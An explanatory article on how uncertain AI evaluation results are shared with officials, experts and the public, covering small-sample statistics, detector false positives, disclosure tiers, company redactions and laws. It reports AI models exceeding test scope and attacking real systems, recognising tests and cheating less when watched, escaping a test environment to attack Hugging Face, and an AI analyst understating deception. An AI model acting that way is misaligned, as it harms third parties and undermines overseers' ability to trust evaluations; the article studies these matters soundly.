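# Tiered disclosure of uncertain AI evaluation results to experts and the public

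## What makes an AI evaluation result uncertain, and what is tiered disclosure?

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, government institutes and outside organisations run their own, and officials and customers rely on the results when deciding whether to trust the model. The evidence is often weak. A tester may see a few bad outcomes in a hundred runs, get an estimate with a wide error range, or have a score from a detector that is prone to false alarms. Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of the same result according to set rules. For example, a government institute might receive the full data while the public gets a summary. Whether the public should receive weak evidence at all, or only approved specialists should, is an open question.

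A safety finding is a harm-related result about what an AI model can do or tends to do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model developed by Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

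A detection finding is a judgment, usually expressed as a score, that AI made or altered some text, image, audio or video. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and seconds later reads "98% AI-generated". If the assignment ruled out AI help, that score can quickly lead to an accusation.

Either sort of result can be a low-confidence finding, which means it could easily be wrong because there is little data, the test may not measure what it should, or false alarms are common.

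### Too few runs

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 100 runs. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate, which would emerge only over a very long series of runs, could be much lower or higher. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The exact method for counts like these is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the rate at which three or more bad outcomes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For 3 in 100, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the data are consistent with a model that misbehaves anywhere from about once in 160 runs to once in 12.

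A result with no bad outcomes is also uncertain. If the true rate of bad outcomes is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Zero bad outcomes in 100 runs is therefore consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, a perfect score still allows a harm rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model whose true rate was one in a thousand would get a perfect score 59% of the time. To reduce that chance below 5%, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts. The same test would take about 300,000 prompts for a harm that occurs once in 100,000, but only 299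 for one that occurs once in a hundred. Kaur concludes that a perfect score is good evidence against common harms but almost no evidence against very rare ones, which include the catastrophes that people worry about most.

The usual method for calculating error bars works poorly with small samples. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that CLT-based intervals fail badly when data are few, and recommends other methods, such as Wilson or Bayesian intervals, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For 3 in 100, the bell-curve formula gives a range from −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates. For 0 in 100, it gives a range of zero width, which would mean the tester had proved the model safe.

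Even an exact interval assumes that the runs are independent, and often they are not. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. In its model card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt and counted prompts, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter. Prompts built from shared templates cause a similar problem. With groups of 25 similar prompts and only a mild correlation within each group, the effective sample size falls to about 29% of the nominal size.

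Small differences between models deserve the same caution. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Estimates that are not simple percentages also have wide ranges. One example is the time horizon published by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

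A small sample usually leaves us unsure how often something happens. For the nine bad runs in 43, the exact confidence interval is very wide, from about 10% to 36%. But those runs are enough to show that Mythos 5 can behave this way, and even a 10% rate would be alarming.

### Tests that do not match real use

Repeating a test narrows the uncertainty range around its result but doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Without an argument linking test prompts to real ones, a clean test result doesn't set an upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

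An AI model can often recognise a test, a difficulty that crash tests and blood tests don't have. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, or real use. Twelve models were asked which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). They were measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

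Models also bring up, unprompted, whether they are being tested. The UK's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or how often it acted differently as a result.

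A reader who learns only that a model suspected it was being tested cannot tell whether to adjust the published rate up or down. The model might behave well because it has recognised a test, as Li and colleagues point out, or behave badly because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of ability, it might deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

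Evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is limited and mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post its author calls "very tentative", peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states and found awareness of a test linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost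 no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgment of whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model so often stated that it was in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the AISI hacking incident and finds that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it means that recognition of a test weakens a reassuring result much more than an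 alarming one.

### False alarms

A false positive is an alarm raised when the thing looked for is absent. How much an alarm means depends on how many false positives come mixed in with the true ones, and this in turn depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing is among all the cases tested. The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value (PPV):

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s \times b}{s \times b + f \times (1-b)}$$

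Here $s$ is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches, $f$ is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, and $b$ is the base rate.

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 200 of 10,000 texts are AI-written, it flags 180 of those and 98 of the 9,800 human texts, so 180 of 278 flags are correct, about 65%. If only 10 of the 10,000 are AI-written, the same detector flags 9 of those and about 100 human texts, so only 9 of 109 flags are correct, about 8%. Risks expressed as counts of cases, like "9 of 109", are called natural frequencies. Schnell's example, in the last two rows below, uses a detector that catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones.

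| Detector | AI-written texts in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is known, but in practice it varies widely. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran detectors on academic writing from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found rates from 0.2% for one method to nearly 100% for several others. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for two leading commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT, though the rates rose when it also counted the label "mixed" as a sign of AI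 use.

Whether an AI detector's result is correct can depend on what counts as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested scientific abstracts that AI had only refined. Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%, despite marketing claims of under 1% false positives. Those flags are false positives only if the teacher permits AI polishing. The score can be just as ambiguous. "98% AI-generated" might mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay, but Schnell notes that it could equally be the estimated share of AI-like sentences, a percentile, or a raw model score rescaled to look like a probability.

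The same arithmetic applies to safety findings when testers search huge sets of records for rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet during tests. The first pass flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Someone who saw only the 9.2 million flags would have greatly overestimated the problem. Automated monitors also miss cases. AISI tuned its monitor for cheating to reduce false positives, and presents the resulting counts as lower bounds.

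### Who gets which part of a result

A result can be divided into four parts: the fact that a finding exists, its conclusion, its numbers, and the evidence behind it, such as prompts and transcripts. In the Mythos 5 case, the conclusion is that the model took unsanctioned actions, the numbers are nine and 43, and the evidence is the record of what the model did in each run. A tiered disclosure rule assigns each part to some or all of four audiences: the developer, government bodies, vetted experts and the public. A vetted expert is someone outside the developer who is approved to see restricted results, and the gatekeeper is whoever decides which audience sees a result. The gatekeeper can redact a document, which means removing part of it before a wider audience sees it, or agree to an embargo, a period in which only chosen parties know of a finding.

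The Canadian guide uses a simpler scheme of three audiences: the public, "trusted actors" such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developers, who may need every detail of a flaw to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has its own tiers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes public, controlled and restricted tiers for research papers. It also separates descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from claims that a model is safe enough to release. This distinction matters when results are uncertain, because people who are told only that a model is "safe enough" can't tell whether that claim rests on 40 runs or 40,000.

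### Four reasons to withhold a result

A gatekeeper may hold a result back because someone could misuse it, readers could misread it, it could be wrong, or it could embarrass its owner or cost them money. Only the risks of misreading and error concern uncertainty.

Misuse is the clearest case of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A reliable jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, is more dangerous to publish than a doubtful one, so the case for secrecy is strongest when the finding is solid. To limit misuse, ISED's guide advises evaluators to withhold jailbreak methods and test questions about weapons. It also advises them to keep part of any test set private, because later models might train on published questions and make the test useless. Neither reason for withholding information is doubt about the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)*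 (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, and include a statement from that party in the report. Both documents recommend publishing uncertainty. ISED's guide recommends confidence intervals in almost every evaluation, and STREAM asks for measures of uncertainty and the number of runs.

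The owner's interest is harder to spot from outside. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text that could increase the risk of misuse, or that was so commercially sensitive that no public benefit justified publishing it. Neither ground covers a result that is only uncertain. Anthropic let its technical staff see the redacted text, promised it to some outside reviewers, and said it would ask all reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or to redact any passage, but it made no redactions.

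These motives can be hard to tell apart. A developer that calls an unflattering result "preliminary" may be right about the data and also glad of a reason not to publish it yet. Readers can check whether the same developer publishes flattering results from equally small samples, and whether it has said how many more runs it would need before publishing.

Errors in a result and misreadings of it also call for different remedies. If 3 bad outcomes in 100 runs might be a fluke, the tester can run the test another thousand times. If the model recognised the test, the tester needs a better one. But people can misread even a sound result. A teacher may know a detector's exact error rates and still take a flag as proof of cheating, when only 9 in 109 flags are correct. A clearer explanation might help that teacher, but more data would not.

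## Who sees AI safety evaluation results today?

Leading AI developers share more of their safety findings with some audiences than with others. They do this under industry guidance, their own policies, agreements with outside evaluators and a growing body of law. Under these rules, who sees a finding depends mainly on how dangerous or commercially sensitive the information is, and seldom on how likely the finding is to be right.

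### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. These tests include benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. The Forum based its reporting tiers on discussions among its member firms and outside experts.

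| Tier | Who sees it | Items that normally stay in the tier | Items that can move with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, participants' backgrounds, study limitations, methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | In-depth methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, model enhancements |
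| Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government bodies | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

Such a report would show the public what kind of test the developer ran, how accurate the model was, how well humans did on the same task, and how the developer rated the overall risk, such as "medium" or "high". It would also include one sample question from a benchmark, with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, removed.

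Trusted networks also get the threat model, a detailed account of how someone could use AI to do harm. For the most serious threats, the Forum would keep most of that account private even from these networks. The networks also see how testers enhanced the model, for example by giving it software tools or extra training to bring out its full ability. The experts disagreed about restricting this information, and many wanted it public. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers publish the effort involved, such as the number of hours spent. This helps readers judge a reassuring result, because a model that can't do a task after ten hours of this work might be able to after a thousand.

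The private tier holds the information an attacker would most want, especially the method for exploiting a particular model. Developers may share the details of a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Until then, members of trusted networks may learn that a weakness exists, but not which model has it or how to exploit it.

Items in the last column of the table can move to a more restricted tier if the result is alarming. A team would normally name the model it tested, but not if naming it would point attackers to a dangerous weakness. The Forum gives inconsistent advice about models already on the market. It recommends naming them even at some risk, so that outside security experts can help, but elsewhere advises against publishing which model has such a weakness. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may withhold most of the potentially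 harmful information and publish little more than the overall risk level.

These tiers all sort information by hazard, and none is meant for results that are merely uncertain. The Forum wants developers to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that sharing it is safe, which is different from being confident that the finding is true.

Uncertain results are still divided between tiers. The Forum puts study limitations, including low statistical power (a study too small to detect the effect it is looking for), in the public tier and doesn't mark them as movable, but it puts the detailed interpretation of results in the trusted tier. Suppose an uplift study with 30 volunteers finds that a model helped them with a harmless laboratory task, but the error range is wide. The public would read that the model helped, that the study was small and that the developer rates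 the risk as medium. Only the trusted network would read the argument about how far success at the harmless task predicts success with a dangerous one, so the public couldn't tell how much the doubt about the result matters.

The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should be more open when they claim that a model *cannot* do something, partly because such a result gives attackers little they can use and partly because outsiders need the details to check the claim. The rule of three supports this view, because the strength of such a claim depends heavily on how many attempts the testers made and how hard they tried.

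A developer can often describe a weak result in two ways, writing either that tests did not show the dangerous ability or that tests could not rule it out. The first wording sounds like a claim that the model lacks the ability, which calls for publishing the result. The second sounds like a warning of possible danger, which gives a reason to keep it secret. If a disclosure rule depends on which way the result points, the developer therefore has some choice over how much to publish, and has more choice the weaker the evidence is.

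### What Anthropic publishes and redacts

The Forum's tiers are advice. Anthropic sets its own disclosure rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it uses test results and safeguards to justify its judgment of the overall level of risk. These reports are separate from the system cards that accompany new models.

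The policy lists four grounds for redacting a risk report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Doubt about a result is not listed, although the list is explicitly open-ended. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general.

Some people inside and outside Anthropic see fuller versions of its reports than the public does. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted one. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review, the reviewers see everything except what the company must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the report and the company, but they may not reveal confidential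 information. They also assess whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any redacted passage bears on their disagreements with Anthropic.

That review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so important that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess" the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) decides whether the redactions meet that standard. Since version 3.2, adopted in April 2026, the Trust can also request a review on its own initiative. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

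Readers of the public versions can sometimes see only that something is missing. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* from February 2026 has a line that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", without the appendix's subject. In the August report, Anthropic admitted to gaps in how it monitors its own AI agents but described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version. According to a security blogger in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this was to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The blogger thought this reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency. Some redactions therefore now guard against a future AI model that might learn from the report how to avoid being caught.

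To check its August redactions, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident secret. A favorable review by the company's own product is weak evidence that the redactions were sound, and Claude acknowledged this conflict of interest. Its objection is harder to dismiss, because the conflict would tend to bias it in Anthropic's favor.

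Anthropic also published results in the August report that were far from certain. It described an unreleased model that scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on an internal index of ability, with wide error bars. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents and its own uncertainty, though it said its arguments probably still supported the old rating. Claude's review added that senior staff had argued on both sides. Without that detail, readers would not have known that the people closest to the evidence disagreed about the rating.

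### What METR could see and publish

Independent evaluators such as METR are the main vetted experts in AI safety. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally.

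METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote one public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more independence than it had when it reviewed Anthropic's misalignment risk report, because Anthropic could veto that review.

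The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A company could also withdraw silently before it approved any of its information for publication, so readers can't tell whether another company began the exercise, disliked what METR found and left. Medical researchers call a similar problem publication bias, where the published studies give too favourable a picture because disappointing ones go unpublished.

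METR also used its own discretion, writing that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions. This is one of the few cases in which an evaluator has openly given low confidence as a reason for withholding a finding. Leaving out weak or marginal claims is normally good practice, but METR described doing so only for unflattering ones. If evaluators hold only unflattering claims to this standard, the published record will be skewed towards reassurance even if every sentence in it is accurate.

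METR published the report's main conclusion even though it was uncertain. METR judged that agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It also published the terms under which it had reached this judgment.

A METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that the company uses to monitor its AI agents. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the four-company assessment. METR published an account of the work on 26 March 2026 but left out some findings, which it first discussed in the Frontier Risk Report.

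METR has seen varying amounts of secret text for its written reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) states that METR received all the redacted text and that Anthropic asked it to judge the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists evidence carried over from an earlier review: a version of that report that included five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on such material, so readers know which conclusions they can't check.

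METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) has two versions, an original and an update covering revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text of its report. Both versions include an appendix on how they differ. Outsiders could therefore compare the two assessments, whereas they usually see only the final text when experts comment privately on a draft.

These arrangements faced their hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical account. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood had worked at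 OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on the last week. The assessment excluded earlier episodes during training and OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum post that presented the findings, disagreed about how independent the investigation was. One pointed out that OpenAI controlled the researchers' access to any future incident and could remove content, and concluded that nobody should call the report independent. Another replied that OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate. The investigators could not run new experiments on the main model involved because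 OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

The lack of access to that model matters more for uncertain conclusions than for plain facts. Logs can establish what the agents did, but a researcher needs to rerun the model many times to find out how often they would do it again, or whether a small change in the instructions would have prevented it. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, which added another source of error. The computing would have cost about $400,000 at list prices. The investigators found that one of these AI analysts had understated how serious a deceptive act was. They disclosed the problem in a footnote, which readers can use to judge how far to trust the other AI-written summaries.

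Access can be restricted even within the organisation that runs an evaluation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six internal levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. They may therefore be unable to get a second opinion from a colleague in the same office, even though a fresh reader is often the one who notices that a sample is too small or a test is measuring the wrong thing.

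A developer can also learn more about its own models by preparing evidence for outsiders. Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts. Its staff found them in August 2026 while assembling material for METR to analyse, and the transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

### What the law sends to officials

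Voluntary company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The European Union supplemented its Act in July 2025 with a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, effective January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, effective January 2027. All three divide information differently between officials and the public.

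| Rule | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The full safety framework and a detailed report on each covered model; reports of serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule; reports of critical incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The safety framework; a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of the largest developers' risk assessments; from 2027, an annual anonymised summary of incidents |
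| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours | Information about the developer's safety protocols |

In the EU, officials see more than the public. A developer that has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sends the EU's AI Office its evaluation results, its reasons for releasing the model, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove material that is commercially sensitive or would weaken its safeguards.

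California puts more weight on publication. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which they used outside evaluators. They may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. Incident reports and assessments of models in internal use are exempt from the state's public records law.

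SB 53 doesn't allow developers to redact information because it is uncertain or might be misunderstood. It also doesn't require them to state how many runs a result is based on or how wide the error range is, so a summary can comply with the law and still omit what a reader would need to recognise a low-confidence finding. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that declared a model incapable of something after a handful of attempts might violate that rule, although there is plenty of room to argue about what counts as "reasonable".

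Most test results also fall outside the incident rules. Under SB 53, a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The exemption is sensible, since otherwise the most thorough testers would file the most incident reports. But it also means officials will often learn of a worrying test result only if the developer includes it in a summary.

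### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, roughly measures openness across the industry. In the December 2025 edition, companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers revised their questions between editions, and harder questions may explain part of the drop. The index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the models, and a company could score well on those while publishing little about its safety tests.

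The STREAM standard is a more direct way to judge how individual test results are reported, and it requires more than the Forum's brief, under which developers need only note concerns about statistical power and other limitations. A developer could follow the Forum's advice by writing that its sample was small, but it would have to report the sample size to meet STREAM.

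## How do members of the public read probabilities and error ranges?

Publishing sample sizes and error ranges helps the public only if people can understand them. Researchers have mostly studied how people interpret such figures using weather forecasts, climate reports, official statistics and medical tests. People often misread probabilities, but many of the mistakes come from how writers present the numbers, which they can fix without hiding anything.

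### What a 30% chance refers to

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York whether a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, where the most common answer was 30% of the time. A few people thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

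Most respondents understood the 30% and could restate it as "3 in 10", but they didn't know what the 3 in 10 referred to, which statisticians call the reference class. The mistake changes the meaning of the forecast, because someone who expects rain for 30% of the time thinks it will definitely rain. It seems to have had little effect on behaviour, though. People who chose "days" would take an umbrella at an average rain probability of 56%, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region".

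Familiarity helped only a little. People in Amsterdam had received such forecasts since 1975, yet most got the question wrong. Across all five cities, the correlation between a correct answer and the share of a person's life spent with these forecasts was only 0.2. Begley's *20 chance of rain 100 chance of innumeracy* describes a later study, led by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, in which many of the 450 college students still confused the chance of rain with its area or duration.

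Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class, for example by saying that in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. They didn't test this wording. Some Italian websites already carried similar explanations. These had little apparent effect on the answers in Milan, but the respondents may never have seen them.

### Probabilities in words

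The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gives its terms for probability fixed numerical meanings. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of these terms on almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while another saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

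| Term | IPCC meaning | Estimates that matched, with the table | Estimates that matched, with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated the probability of near-certain claims and overestimated that of remote risks. Including numbers in the sentence raised the overall share of answers that matched the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

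Some of the remaining error comes from the definitions. Budescu and his colleagues worked out what the terms mean to ordinary Americans and used those meanings to rescore the Australian and British answers. About 40% of the answers matched, up from 26% with the original definitions.

Words can also affect what people think of the scientists. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) reports on a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents. Some IPCC terms gave the impression that scientists were divided or that their predictions were extreme.

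Anthropic and METR also state major conclusions about AI risk in words such as "very low" and "plausibly". If the public reads these terms the way it reads the IPCC's, "very low" will suggest a higher risk than intended. A number next to the word would help prevent this.

### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

A gatekeeper might fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public distrust the result and the people behind it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this concern in four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, and a field test on the BBC News website.

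In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Every version gave a best estimate. Some readers saw only the estimate, some also saw a range (for unemployment, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others also read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement caused a statistically significant drop. It also reduced trust in the report's writers, from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range did not.

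The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty in a news-style article. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers thought the figure no more uncertain than when it appeared without the word. The fourth experiment used statistics on migration, a more divisive subject. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from other readers.

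The researchers then pooled the four experiments. The table shows the effect of each format compared with a bare number, in standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium).

| Outcome | Numerical range | Explicit verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

In the field test, 1,531 readers of a live BBC article about unemployment answered a short survey. Each had seen the figure written as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain than those who saw the bare number did, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

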